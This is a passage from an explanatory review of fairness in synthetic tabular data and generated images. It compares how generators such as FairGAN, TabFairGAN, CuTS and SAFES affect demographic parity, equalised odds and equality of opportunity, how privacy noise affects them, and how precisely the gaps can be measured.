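Deleting the group column leads to the same classifier and decisions as randomising it. The only difference is that users can no longer compute a gap between groups on the synthetic data. A randomised column may be worse than a missing one because it gives false reassurance. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes a user who checks such a column, concludes that the data are fair and confidently deploys a discriminatory model.

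### Tests on real records

Xu and colleagues ran this comparison on the Adult dataset when they introduced FairGAN. They generated five datasets with each of four generators: an ordinary generative adversarial network, FairGAN, and the two simpler versions of FairGAN that in effect shuffle the sex column. They trained classifiers without sex as an input and tested them on synthetic and real records. The table gives the average results for a linear support vector machine, which separates high earners from low earners with a straight boundary.

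| Training data | Parity gap on synthetic records | Parity gap on real records | Accuracy on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | – | 0.178 | 0.847 |
| Ordinary generator | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.836 |
| Sex assigned at random | 0.002 | 0.158 | 0.834 |
| Adversary, but first discriminator can't see sex | 0.007 | 0.158 | 0.836 |
| FairGAN | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.822 |

FairGAN ranked last among the three fair generators on synthetic records, but it was the only one that removed much of the gap on real records. The ordinary generator also looked fairer on its own synthetic records than on real ones, even though it was not designed to be fair.

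However, FairGAN's real-data gap varied widely over the five datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.042, almost as large as the average gap. For a decision tree, the average gap was 0.075 and the standard deviation was 0.064. Generated features that are unrelated to the generated sex can still be related to real sex, contrary to what Xu and colleagues argue. In the postcode example, the shuffled groups match perfectly, but postcode still reveals the real group.

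TabFairGAN, which penalises the gap in the generated labels, has a similar problem. In *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues (2022) reproduced some of its results and examined how they changed as the generator traded accuracy for fairness. They measured the gap in the synthetic labels, trained a classifier on the synthetic records and tested it on real data. Over most of the range of this trade-off, the gap was small in the synthetic labels but large in the classifier's predictions for real people.

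The two disagreed less when the penalty was very large or very small, but for uninteresting reasons. A very large penalty made the generator give nearly every record the most common outcome, which left little for a classifier to learn. When the penalty was very small, the labels were not fair to begin with.

Later tests by Vero and colleagues suggest the outcome depends heavily on the dataset. XGBoost trained on TabFairGAN's records had a very small gap on Adult, but on COMPAS its gap between Black and white defendants was 0.19, compared with 0.13 when trained on real data. On a large set of patient records, the gap between people above and below 60 fell only from 0.51 to 0.40. These figures do not include the gaps in the generated labels, so part of the failure may have come from the generator rather than the move to real people.

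CuTS, which tests a classifier on reference data during training, reduced the gap to 0.05 on COMPAS and 0.14 on the patient records. Compared with real data, accuracy fell by about one percentage point on COMPAS, but from 81.0% to 70.9% on the patient records.

Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021), in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, trained logistic regression to predict income from bias-corrected synthetic records and tested it on real ones. Across 50 independently generated datasets, the classifiers treated men and women nearly equally and predicted almost as well as those trained on real data. But they tested only one kind of classifier, and Le Quy and colleagues' results show that logistic regression can look fair on data that produce a biased decision tree.

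### Fairness at every cut-off

Software usually approves anyone who scores at least 0.5, but a cautious lender might require 0.8. A classifier that approves both groups at the same rate with one cut-off may not do so with another.

The "naively fair" data that Krchova and colleagues warn about are a good example. Copying Group 0's repayers until they make up 60% of the group removes the gap in the labels. Of the group's original 30 repayers, 14 live in the north and 16 in the south, so copying them raises the repayment rate in both areas, from 70% to 78% in the north and from 20% to 43% in the south.

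A classifier that uses only postcode gives everyone in an area the same score. With a cut-off of 0.5, training on the resampled data changes nothing. The classifier still approves the north and refuses the south, so the gap for real applicants is still 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.3, the gap would fall from 0.60 to zero because the classifier would approve everyone. With a cut-off of 0.75, the gap would rise from zero to 0.60, because a classifier trained on the original data would approve nobody, but one trained on the resampled data would approve the north.

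In the postcode example, resampling lowers Krchova and colleagues' measure, the average gap over 101 cut-offs, from 0.30 to 0.21, even though nothing changes at a cut-off of 0.5. The average also includes cut-offs so low that everyone passes and so high that almost nobody does, where the gap is bound to be small. A lender's actual gap can therefore be much larger than the average.

In the Adult experiment that Krchova and colleagues ran with XGBoost, the gap must have been small at nearly every cut-off when their correction was at full strength. The average gap was then 0.013, and the standard deviation of the gaps across cut-offs and ten synthetic datasets was 0.008, down from 0.122 without the correction.

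They found similar results in Dutch census data, where 63% of men and 33% of women held prestigious jobs. The average gap fell from 0.291 to 0.018, while AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.862. They did not test naively fair data in the same way.

According to Krchova and colleagues, fairness carries over under two conditions. The generator must reproduce the real distribution well, and the downstream classifier must be able to predict the label about as well as the generator can. The publisher cannot control the second condition.

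### Noise added for privacy

Many publishers add random noise to protect the people in the original data, and this can change the gaps as well. Differential privacy has a strength parameter, ε. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs, the generator M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy and requires more noise. *SAFES* (Giddens, Lang and Liu, 2024) describes values up to 1 as strong protection, but notes that the US Census Bureau has used 19.61.

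The same amount of noise matters more in a small group. Suppose a generator uses a count of the people in Group 0 who repay. The standard way to release that count with ε = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. The count of 30 could easily become 16 or 44, which would change the group's base rate from 0.30 to 0.16 or 0.44. In a group of 10,000, the same noise would typically change the base rate by about 0.001.

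Andrey and colleagues say that noise is likely to favour larger groups, but that it has had opposite effects in different generators and the direction of its effect is generally unpredictable. They tried training a separate generator on each group. Because the groups contain different people, each generator can use 99% of the privacy allowance, with the other 1% reserved for estimating group sizes. Each generator can learn patterns specific to its group, but it has fewer records for learning the patterns that all groups share. The researchers aim for equal usefulness, so their method does not necessarily reduce any of the three gaps.

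Noise can also shrink a gap by destroying information. Giddens and colleagues propose SAFES, a procedure that first generates private data and then applies a separate fairness step. In one version, this step alters features and labels within set limits. They ran SAFES on Adult and COMPAS with values of ε from 0.01 to 10, repeating each setting up to 35 times. They then trained logistic regression on the resulting data and tested it on real records.

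At the smallest values of ε, private data without a fairness step had smaller gaps than the original data, and SAFES did no better. Predictions were poor in both cases. At somewhat larger values, including some below 1, the fairness step reduced the gaps while the data remained about as useful as the original. Very strong noise could also leave the fairness step without a solution, as happened on COMPAS in about 30% of attempts with the two smallest values of ε and the stricter fairness setting.

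Another version of SAFES reweights the records instead, so that group and label become unrelated during training. In the loan data, each repayer in Group 0 would count as 1.5 people and each repayer in Group 1 as 0.75. With postcode as the only feature, a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would still approve applicants from the north and refuse those from the south.

Giddens and colleagues tested this version on the German Credit dataset. Reweighting the real data reduced the difference in selection rates between men and women from 0.187 to 0.127, and accuracy hardly changed, at 0.760. When they reweighted data from a neural network generator instead, women's average selection rate was 0.033 higher than men's, but accuracy was only 0.613. With privacy noise at ε = 5, the difference was 0.020 and accuracy was 0.572. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the generator rather than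 the noise. About 70% of the people in the dataset have the same label, so predicting that label for everyone would have been more accurate than either synthetic version.

The choice of generator also affects whether a fairness gap measured on synthetic records can be trusted. *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models* (2021) tested classifiers trained on private synthetic data from the QUAIL and PrivBayes frameworks. It reports that the effect on fairness varied with the generator, and that classifiers tended to be less fair on real records than on synthetic ones. Pereira and colleagues had better results with MWEM PGM, which reproduces noisy counts from the real table. With ε above 5, classifiers trained on its data were close to those trained on real data in AUROC and fairness. Testing on its synthetic records also gave results similar to testing on real ones.

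Angelozzi and Arcolezi published a broader comparison, *Where to Intervene?*, in July 2026. They used Adult, COMPAS, Utah census records and simulated data, and generated private versions with AIM, another generator based on noisy counts. They found that privacy alone can worsen both accuracy and fairness, and that standard fairness methods applied afterwards can repair part of the damage. How much they repair depends on the metric, on ε and on the stage at which the method intervenes.

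Methods that adjust a trained classifier's decisions generally gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but a publisher can't use them. They include the equalised odds adjustment from Hardt and colleagues and a method that changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Reweighting consistently improved fairness, especially demographic parity, but often reduced accuracy. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy close to that of private data without a fairness method, but reduced the gaps between groups less.

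### How precisely can anyone measure a gap?

Even with a good generator and real test records, a measured gap is only an estimate. Chance affects which people are in the test set, and this matters most when a group is small. The standard error of a gap in true positive rates is

√(T_a(1 − T_a)/n_a + T_b(1 − T_b)/n_b)

where n_a and n_b are the numbers of truly positive people tested in each group. With 50 in each group and a true positive rate of 0.8, this is √(0.0032 + 0.0032), or 0.08.

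A classifier that met equality of opportunity exactly would therefore show a gap above 0.08 in about a third of such tests. Averaging the gap over repeated tests with new people would give about 0.06 rather than zero, because each gap is an absolute value and differences in opposite directions don't cancel.

To reduce the standard error to 0.02, a tester would need 800 truly positive people in each group. Group 0 has a base rate of 0.3, so the tester would have to test almost 2,700 of its members. Demographic parity is easier to measure because it uses everyone in the group, not only the truly positive people. Krchova and colleagues chose datasets with more than 1,000 women in the test set. If there were at least as many men, the standard error of a parity gap could not exceed about 0.022.

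German Credit is far smaller. Vero and colleagues used 800 of its records for training and 200 for testing, with foreign-worker status as the protected attribute. They trained each fair generator five times, drew five datasets from each trained version and tested XGBoost on the same 200 people every time.

| Training data | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
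| Real records | 74.0% | 0.28 | – |
| TabFairGAN | 64.0% | 0.09 | 0.064 |
| CuTS | 73.6% | 0.10 | 0.091 |

CuTS was clearly more accurate than TabFairGAN, but we can't tell from these results which was fairer. The gap for CuTS averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.091, so the single dataset a publisher releases could easily have a gap close to zero or close to 0.2.

The standard deviation covers only differences between synthetic datasets, not the error from testing on one particular set of 200 people. If ten of those people belonged to the smaller group, changing the decision for one of them would change that group's selection rate by 0.10, as much as the average gap.

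The German Credit results from Giddens and colleagues have a similar problem, which the averaging makes harder to see. The averages kept the sign of each difference, so datasets that favoured men offset those that favoured women. With privacy noise, the average difference was 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.068. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about half of the individual datasets would have had a gap of more than 0.05 in either direction.

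When Vero and colleagues added privacy noise with ε = 1 to CuTS on German Credit, the smaller group disappeared from the generated data, so they could not measure a gap between the groups.

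## What happens to the other metrics when a generator is constrained on one?

A generator can only close a gap in selection rates by changing some people's decisions, and the effect on the other two metrics depends on whose decisions change. Suppose it copies the 200 loan applicants but relabels 30 of Group 0's 70 defaulters as repayers. Each group then has 60 positive labels, and a downstream classifier that learns these labels perfectly selects 60% of each group. Under the real labels, the classifier approves every repayer in both groups, so equality of opportunity holds too. But it also approves 30 of Group 0's defaulters and none of Group 1's, so equalised odds fails, with false positive rates of 0.43 for Group 0 and 0 for Group 1.

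The generator could instead relabel 30 of Group 1's 60 repayers as defaulters. The classifier would then select 30% of each group and approve no defaulters. It would approve every repayer in Group 0 but only half of those in Group 1, so equality of opportunity would fail. A mixed repair, with 15 changes in each group, makes the groups' approval rates differ for both repayers and defaulters.

| Repair | Selection rate in both groups | True positive rate: Group 1, Group 0 | False positive rate: Group 1, Group 0 |
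|---|---|---|---|
| Raise Group 0 | 0.60 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.43 |
| Lower Group 1 | 0.30 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Half of each | 0.45 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.21 |

Equalised odds fails in every row. Each repair also causes 30 mistakes, the fewest that demographic parity allows here. In the first row these are loans that default, and in the second they are refusals of people who would have repaid.

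### Who decides the direction?

The example assumes that the classifier can identify the people whose labels changed. If the generator relabels 30 of the 70 defaulters in Group 0 at random, nothing in their records distinguishes them from the other 40. Suppose the features otherwise separate repayers from defaulters. Each defaulter in Group 0 then has a 43% chance of a positive label, so a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 rejects all 70. It selects 60 people from one group and 30 from the other, the same as without the repair.

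The direction in which the gap is closed matters for imperfect classifiers too. The original loan classifier approves 56 people in Group 1 and 38 in Group 0. A lender could close the gap upwards by approving 18 of Group 0's 62 refused applicants at random. Most of those 62 are defaulters, so the group's false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.43, while its true positive rate rises only from 0.80 to 0.86. The lender could instead close the gap downwards by refusing 18 of Group 1's 56 approved applicants at random. Most of those 56 are repayers, so the group's true positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.54, while its false positive rate falls only from 0.20 to 0.14.

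Some generators, such as TabFairGAN, leave the direction of the change to chance or to the optimiser. *TABFAIRGDT* can reverse any leaf if doing so would narrow the gap, whether that turns refusals into approvals or approvals into refusals.

Giddens and colleagues, by contrast, set the direction by limiting how far their SAFES procedure may alter a record. In their Adult experiment, a high income could become a low one with a probability of at most 0.1, while changes from low to high were unrestricted. This favours upward repair, so more of the damage should appear in false positive rates. For COMPAS, they limited changes to the reoffending label equally in both directions.

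### Constraining the error rates instead

Now suppose a generator keeps the real base rates and makes the features match across groups within each label. If real applicants' features match in the same way, the original classifier, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, meets equalised odds but has a demographic parity gap of 0.18. A better classifier, with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, would select 58% of Group 1 and 34% of Group 0, which widens the gap to 0.24 without any change by the data's publisher.

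Equality of opportunity constrains selection rates even less. If both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and Group 1 has a false positive rate of 0.2, the selection gap depends on the share of defaulters the lender approves in Group 0. The gap is 0.285 if the lender approves 5% of them and disappears if it approves 46%. A generator constrained only on true positive rates could produce either result.

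### Why the metrics sometimes improve together

In experiments, constraining one metric often improves the others too. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because many classifiers start out favouring the same group on every rate. The table shows how the differences between groups change for such a classifier as a lender gradually shifts approvals from Group 1 to Group 0. A positive difference means Group 1 has the higher rate.

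| Stage | Group 1: true positive, false positive | Group 0: true positive, false positive | Selection difference | True positive difference | False positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Halfway | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| End | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.3 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

All three metrics improve up to the halfway point. After that, demographic parity keeps improving, but the two groups' error rates separate again in the opposite direction. The predictive signal stays at 0.6 in both groups throughout, so weaker prediction does not cause this separation.

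Most papers publish absolute gaps, which hide the fact that a different group now has the lower true positive rate. From the first row to the last, the selection gap falls from 0.38 to 0.02 while both error-rate gaps stay at 0.20, so a reader who sees only absolute gaps might conclude that demographic parity had no drawback.

The halfway point can be estimated for Adult. According to Smola and Smola's figures, the most predictive classifier that satisfies equalised odds exactly has a demographic parity gap of about 0.13 on this dataset, while ordinary classifiers trained on the real data have a gap of about 0.18. A generator can therefore remove roughly the first 0.05 of the gap and improve the other metrics as well. Reducing the gap much further means either unequal error rates or weaker prediction.

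### One dataset, two constraints

The Fairness GAN experiments offer a rare comparison of two fairness constraints on the same images. Sattigeri and colleagues trained one generator for demographic parity and another for equality of opportunity, then trained one classifier on the real images and one on each generator's output. They tested all three classifiers on held-out real images.

The experiments used two sets of photographs. CelebA contains 202,599 pictures of celebrities, with "attractive" as the positive label. The experiments on it compared men with women, and then people with darker skin with people with lighter skin. The other set contains 1,501 pictures of football players from European leagues. Its positive label means that a player received at most 0.12 yellow and red cards per match, and the groups are again darker and lighter skin.

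However, the row labelled "demographic parity" in the paper's table of results contains the difference between the groups' error rates, not their selection rates. A classifier can have equal error rates and very unequal selection rates, for example if it wrongly approves a fifth of one group and wrongly refuses a fifth of the other.

The published figures are detailed enough to recover the selection rates. If a group's false positive rate is F, its false negative rate is M and its overall error rate is e, then

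e = pM + (1 − p)F, so p = (F − e)/(F − M)

For the darker-skinned players, the classifier trained on real images had F = 0.203, M = 0.820 and e = 0.546, which gives a base rate p of 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.44 for lighter-skinned players. The other two classifiers give the same base rates, as expected, because all three were tested on the same images. The selection rate is then p(1 − M) + (1 − p)F.

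The selection gaps in the table come from this arithmetic. The false positive gaps are differences between published rates, and the other columns are as published.

| Groups and training data | Published "demographic parity" | Selection gap | True positive gap | False positive gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA by sex, real | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.291 | 0.312 | 0.202 |
| CelebA by sex, parity version | 0.026 | 0.39 | 0.225 | 0.283 | 0.291 |
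| CelebA by sex, opportunity version | 0.051 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.256 | 0.266 |
| CelebA by skin tone, real | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.195 |
| CelebA by skin tone, parity version | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.109 | 0.147 | 0.339 |
| CelebA by skin tone, opportunity version | 0.020 | 0.15 | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.324 |
| Football players, real | 0.107 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.460 |
| Football players, parity version | 0.063 | 0.20 | 0.195 | 0.188 | 0.512 |
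| Football players, opportunity version | 0.060 | 0.06 | 0.018 | 0.137 | 0.506 |

(Some published true positive gaps differ slightly from the published rates. For CelebA by sex, the rates for the first classifier differ by 0.301 instead of 0.291.)

In the football results, the parity version widened the selection gap from 0.03 to 0.20 and the true positive gap from 0.015 to 0.195. The results look like a trade-off because the published "demographic parity" figure fell from 0.107 to 0.063. Sattigeri and colleagues take this as a sign that fairness definitions can behave in "weird ways", but the selection gap suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the parity version made demographic parity worse too.

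The football classifiers saw only faces, so it is unsurprising that none could predict who would receive few cards. With the parity version, the predictive signal was −0.04 in both groups, slightly worse than chance. When there is no signal, a group's true positive, false positive and selection rates are nearly equal. The three gaps of about 0.19 or 0.20 therefore all reflect the same difference, which is that the classifier approved 33% of lighter-skinned players and 13% of darker-skinned ones.

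The opportunity version kept the true positive gap small on this dataset, at 0.018, while the false positive gap rose from 0.06 to 0.14. One would expect this from a constraint that does not restrict false positives, but the evidence is weak. The test set had about 450 players, and the published rates imply that only about 40 of them had darker skin and a negative label, so the false positive gap has a standard error of about 0.08.

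On CelebA, the published difference in error rates between women and men is only 0.045, which makes a very unequal classifier look nearly fair. The classifier trained on real images labelled 71% of women and 21% of men as attractive. It made many mistakes for both sexes, mostly false positives for women and false negatives for men, but the error rate counts both kinds of mistake the same way.

Both generators narrowed every real gap on this dataset. The selection gap fell from 0.50 to 0.39 with the parity version and to 0.40 with the opportunity version. All the gaps had favoured women and none reversed, so these results fall in the first half of the path described above. Weaker prediction also narrowed the selection gap. With the parity version, the signal fell from 0.47 to 0.30 for women and from 0.49 to 0.36 for men. Through the base-rate term alone, this drop accounts for between half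 and two thirds of the fall in the selection gap, depending on which group is the reference.

The skin-tone results are odder, because the opportunity version came closer to demographic parity than the version designed for it, with a selection gap of 0.15 compared with 0.19. The parity version also widened the false positive gap from 0.085 to 0.147. But the two versions differ less than you might expect from their names, because each applies its fairness penalty only to the generated labels.

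A fourth dataset, from the drawing game *Quick, Draw!*, consists of sketches of power outlets by British and Canadian users, with a positive label if the game recognised the drawing. The opportunity version reduced the true positive gap from 0.053 to 0.024, the false positive gap from 0.106 to 0.071 and the selection gap from about 0.13 to 0.09. The parity version halved the false positive gap, but it slightly increased the true positive gap, to 0.061, and hardly changed the selection gap.

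### All three metrics on Adult

CuTS, the generator that trains a small classifier inside its training loop, seems to provide the best evidence against a trade-off. Vero and colleagues measured all three metrics between men and women on the Adult dataset, using XGBoost. The only fairness command in their published settings is to keep the demographic parity gap small.

| Training data | Demographic parity gap (accuracy) | Equalised odds gap (accuracy) | Equality of opportunity gap (accuracy) |
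|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.18 (85.4%) | 0.08 (85.4%) | 0.09 (85.4%) |
| CuTS | 0.01 (82.1%) | 0.03 (84.5%) | 0.02 (84.5%) |
| TabFairGAN | 0.02 (79.8%) | 0.04 (82.6%) | 0.02 (82.6%) |
| DECAF, demographic parity version | 0.08 (66.8%) | 0.07 (66.8%) | 0.07 (66.8%) |
| PreFair, with privacy noise | 0.04 (80.2%) | 0.01 (80.2%) | 0.02 (80.2%) |

The three gaps in the CuTS row are all close to zero, but they come from different training runs, since CuTS's accuracy is 82.1% in the first column and 84.5% in the other two. Vero and colleagues note that CuTS can target any differentiable fairness measure, so they may have targeted a different one in each run. They don't list the commands for the other two columns.

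The figures in that row also cannot all come from a single classifier. About a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income, so an accuracy of 84.5% requires a predictive signal of at least (0.845 − 0.75)/0.25, or 0.38. But a selection gap of 0.01 and an error-rate gap of 0.03 would limit the signal to about 0.2, given the base-rate gap of 0.199.

The same reasoning gives a minimum error-rate gap for the run that achieved near-parity. Its accuracy of 82.1% requires a signal of at least 0.28, and a classifier with that much signal and a selection gap of 0.01 must have a gap of about 0.04 or more in one of its error rates. So CuTS may well have reduced the equalised odds gap from the real data's 0.08 while targeting demographic parity, but not to 0.03.

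Vero and colleagues define the equalised odds gap as the larger of the true positive and false positive gaps, so it can never be smaller than the equality of opportunity gap. Yet it is smaller in six of the nine rows in these tables, including the row for real data. Averaging the two gaps instead of taking the larger would explain the numbers. They also describe their income label as 1 for people who earn less than $50,000. If they used this coding for the metrics, their equality of opportunity figures compare low-earning men with low-earning women.

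DECAF has the same accuracy in every column, so it shows more clearly how a demographic parity repair affects the other metrics. The selection gap fell from 0.18 to 0.08, while the other two gaps barely moved. But DECAF's accuracy of 66.8% is lower than a constant prediction would achieve. The classifier may still be informative and just approve too many people, but its small gaps are poor evidence of useful fairness. The results also varied widely across repeated runs on Adult, with a standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.07 for each gap.

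A milder version of DECAF, which removes only the edge from sex to income, had an equalised odds gap of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for real data. Its equality of opportunity gap was 0.15. Removing the direct influence of sex may have made the error rates less equal, but the standard deviation was 0.10 or more, so the difference could be due to chance.

PreFair is a differentially private generator that blocks chosen links between columns when it models the data. It follows a causal rule that sex may influence income only through columns the user considers legitimate. It does not target any of the three metrics directly, but all three gaps were small in what appears to be one set of classifiers. The small gaps came with a weaker signal, which cannot be much above (0.04 + 0.02)/0.199, or 0.30, about half of what Smola and Smola found possible on Adult under exact equalised odds.

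### Results from recent generators

Recent papers on fair generators still tend to report one metric, or two that are hard to compare. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (July 2026) gives ratios for demographic parity and equalised odds, where 1 is ideal. Its generator learns the distribution of records within each group, then draws equal numbers of records from the two groups. The paper argues that this produces demographic parity "by construction".

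Drawing equal numbers from each group leaves the difference between the groups' records intact. The loan data already have 100 people in each group, and their base rates still differ by 0.30. The paper's formula for the remaining gap is zero only if a classifier selects both kinds of record at the same rate. Any improvement must therefore come from how the model learns and generates the records.

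The improvements were still large. Each cell below gives the demographic parity ratio followed by the equalised odds ratio, for classifiers tested on real records. FairTGAN is an earlier generative adversarial network with a fairness penalty, and Bank is a set of marketing records with age as the protected attribute.

| Dataset | Real records | FairTGAN | *FairDiffuseVQVAE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.309, 0.193 | 0.554, 0.697 | 0.533, 0.594 |
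| Bank | 0.402, 0.367 | 0.338, 0.158 | 0.687, 0.697 |
| COMPAS | 0.675, 0.645 | 0.448, 0.392 | 0.885, 0.767 |

The two ratios moved in the same direction in all six comparisons with real data, including the two in which FairTGAN made both worse. This is consistent with a setting where one group starts with lower rates on every measure. On Adult, the classifier trained on real records selected the less favoured sex at 31% of the other's rate, so the gap could narrow a lot before the difference in any error rate reversed.

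Prediction was worse, however, with an average AUROC of 0.708 for the new generator, compared with 0.860 for TabSyn, a generator with no fairness aim. The fairness ratios also had standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.24 over three training runs. For each metric, *FairDiffuseVQVAE* reports the better result from two classifiers, so the demographic parity ratio may come from logistic regression and the equalised odds ratio from a neural network, in which case no single classifier achieved both.

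The paper mainly compares its method with FairTabDDPM, a fair diffusion model, and reports double the average equalised odds ratio. But five of the six ratios it lists for FairTabDDPM are identical to those for TabDDPM, the version without a fairness penalty. This looks like a copying error, so the size of the reported advantage is unreliable.

*TABFAIRGDT* reports only demographic parity and leaves other definitions to future work, but its published base rates allow a rough check of them. In the Dutch census data, the base-rate gap between men and women was 0.30. A classifier trained on the real data had a selection gap of 0.188, and the fair generator reduced it to 0.062.

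Suppose the predictive signal among women was 0.6 both before and after the repair, which is plausible for classifiers with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.873. The base-rate term would then be about 0.18. Before the repair, this would account for nearly the whole selection gap, so equalised odds may already have been close to holding. Afterwards, at least one error rate would have to be about 0.12 higher for women than for men. The generator would then have moved the classifier away from equalised odds even as it cut the demographic parity gap by two thirds. The paper doesn't report the error rates needed to check this.

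For the German Credit data, Giddens and colleagues report the signed difference in selection rates between women and men, and the signed average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates.

| Training data | Selection difference | Average error-rate difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | −0.187 | −0.146 | 0.764 |
| Real records, reweighted | −0.127 | −0.087 | 0.760 |
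| Synthetic records, reweighted | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.613 |
| Private synthetic records, reweighted | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.572 |

Reweighting the real records reduced both differences by 0.06, but both still favoured men. The synthetic records brought both averages close to zero, but the classifiers trained on them predicted poorly. The near-zero error-rate average is also weak evidence of equalised odds, because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

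In experiments on Adult and COMPAS, Giddens and colleagues constrained the share of positive labels in each group. Their charts show that the disadvantaged group had the higher false negative rate in several cases. Truly positive people in that group were therefore still more likely to be refused, which violates equality of opportunity.

Generators without any fairness constraint can also disturb the error rates. In *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) compared five generators on two sets of health records, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. They measured equalised odds, equal accuracy and equal precision across groups, but not demographic parity. They ran DECAF without cutting any edges because ethnicity can matter for a diagnosis and they didn't want to remove its influence.

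One of the five, BayesBoost, creates extra records for groups that a model predicts badly, and nearly doubled the share of some minorities. Alattal and colleagues found that it preserved both accuracy and fairness best. The neural network generators often made fairness worse, and in some settings the equalised odds ratio was more than 100% away from its ideal value of 1. On the diabetes data, two of these generators also produced records so poor that a random forest trained on them was right only about 54% of the time, compared with 91% for one trained on real data. Errors that large could worsen any of the metrics, even if there were no trade-off between them.

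Of the neural generators, the variational autoencoder, which compresses records and then reconstructs them, preserved equalised odds best. But the sample of its diabetes data that Alattal and colleagues show contains no Asian patients, the group whose treatment the study set out to measure. Equalised odds could still be calculated because the test used real patients.

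## How do the metrics apply to generated images and text?

Equalised odds and equality of opportunity compare true or false positive rates, which can only be calculated when there is a correct answer for each output, such as whether a loan applicant repaid. They can't be applied to images generated from the prompt "a doctor", because a picture of a woman and a picture of a man both fit the prompt. The Fairness GAN avoided this problem by generating a label with every face. Without such labels, one can only set a target for how often each group should appear over many images. Error rates are also meaningful when a generator restores a blurred photograph of a real person, or when a language model makes a decision about a real person.

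### Equal shares or representative shares?

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) identifies two competing targets in the research. One is equal shares, such as half men and half women for every occupation, which this literature calls demographic parity. The other is proportional representation, or matching the shares in a real population.

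The two can be far apart. In an example from Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, a language model gives the racial breakdown of doctors as 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Out of 100 images, a representative set would show about 55, 20, 6 and 19 people from these groups, and an equal set would show 25 from each. Nizam and Davis score a set of images by its distance from the chosen target:

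Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the share of group i in the images and qᵢ is its target share. Each of these two sets scores about zero against its own target and 0.13 against the other.

An equal-shares target is also stricter than demographic parity for a classifier. If we treat occupation as the outcome, demographic parity requires only that the depicted group be independent of occupation. A generator that showed 30% women for every occupation would satisfy demographic parity but miss the equal-shares target. A representative generator would usually fail both, because real occupations have different mixes of groups.

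Current systems often miss the representative target too. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. In another study they cite, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only about 10% of those in the generated images, so the generator amplified the imbalance in its training data.

Nizam and Davis let the user choose the target. Their system splits a prompt into versions such as "a doctor who is Asian" and generates images from each version in proportion to its target share. They tested it with 36 prompts on four generators and found that skin tones moved in the intended direction. They measured skin tone because race can't be read reliably from a face. Workforce statistics describe race, so Nizam and Davis could calculate the distance from the target only when the target was a mix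 of skin tones.

Asking for diversity in the prompt is less dependable. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral and diversity-seeking prompts for five occupations on five generators. When asked for diversity, some generators produced a more varied set of people, some overcorrected until the people were unrealistically uniform, and some barely changed their output.

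Checking one attribute at a time can also miss an imbalance. Suppose half of the people in a set of images are women and half are Black, but all the women are white and all the men are Black. Sex and race each look balanced, yet there are no Black women. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) addresses this by measuring the largest gap between generated and reference shares across a collection of groups, which can include combinations of attributes. If each combination made up a quarter of the reference data, the gap here would be 0.25.

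Small samples are also a problem. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) tests seven generators on 100 prompts covering 50 occupations, with ten images per prompt in each condition. A generator that depicted men and women with equal probability would produce five of each only about a quarter of the time, so the result for any single prompt is weak evidence of whether the generator is biased.

### Errors in labelling the images

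Researchers usually rely on a classifier to label the people in generated images, and its mistakes change the measured shares. Let p be the true share of women, and let α_w and α_m be the classifier's accuracy on images of women and of men. On average, the measured share of women is

pα_w + (1 − p)(1 − α_m)

If the classifier correctly labels 95% of women and 99% of men, a generator that produces exactly 50% women appears to produce 48%, and one that produces 52% appears almost perfectly balanced. An improvement from 52% to 50% would make the generator appear less balanced.

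Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, measured the size of this problem by having people label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators. Even with a gender classifier about 97% accurate, the measured share was off by 4.98% of its true value. Some published fairness improvements were smaller than that, at 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%. Teo and colleagues' correction, which in effect solves the formula above for p, reduced the error to 0.62%.

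The correction requires knowing how accurate the classifier is on the kind of images being measured. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tests FairFace, a widely used face classifier, on real photographs and on images generated from explicit prompts such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female". This is sensible, but faces generated from explicit prompts may be easier to classify than those from a neutral prompt.

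Race is harder to label than gender. The FairFace classifier labels race correctly about 71% of the time on its own dataset, which has seven racial categories. Errors like these can make a skewed generator look more diverse than it is. If they were spread evenly over the other six categories, a generator that depicted only white people would appear to produce about 71% white faces and almost 5% from each other group.

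### Restoring a real face

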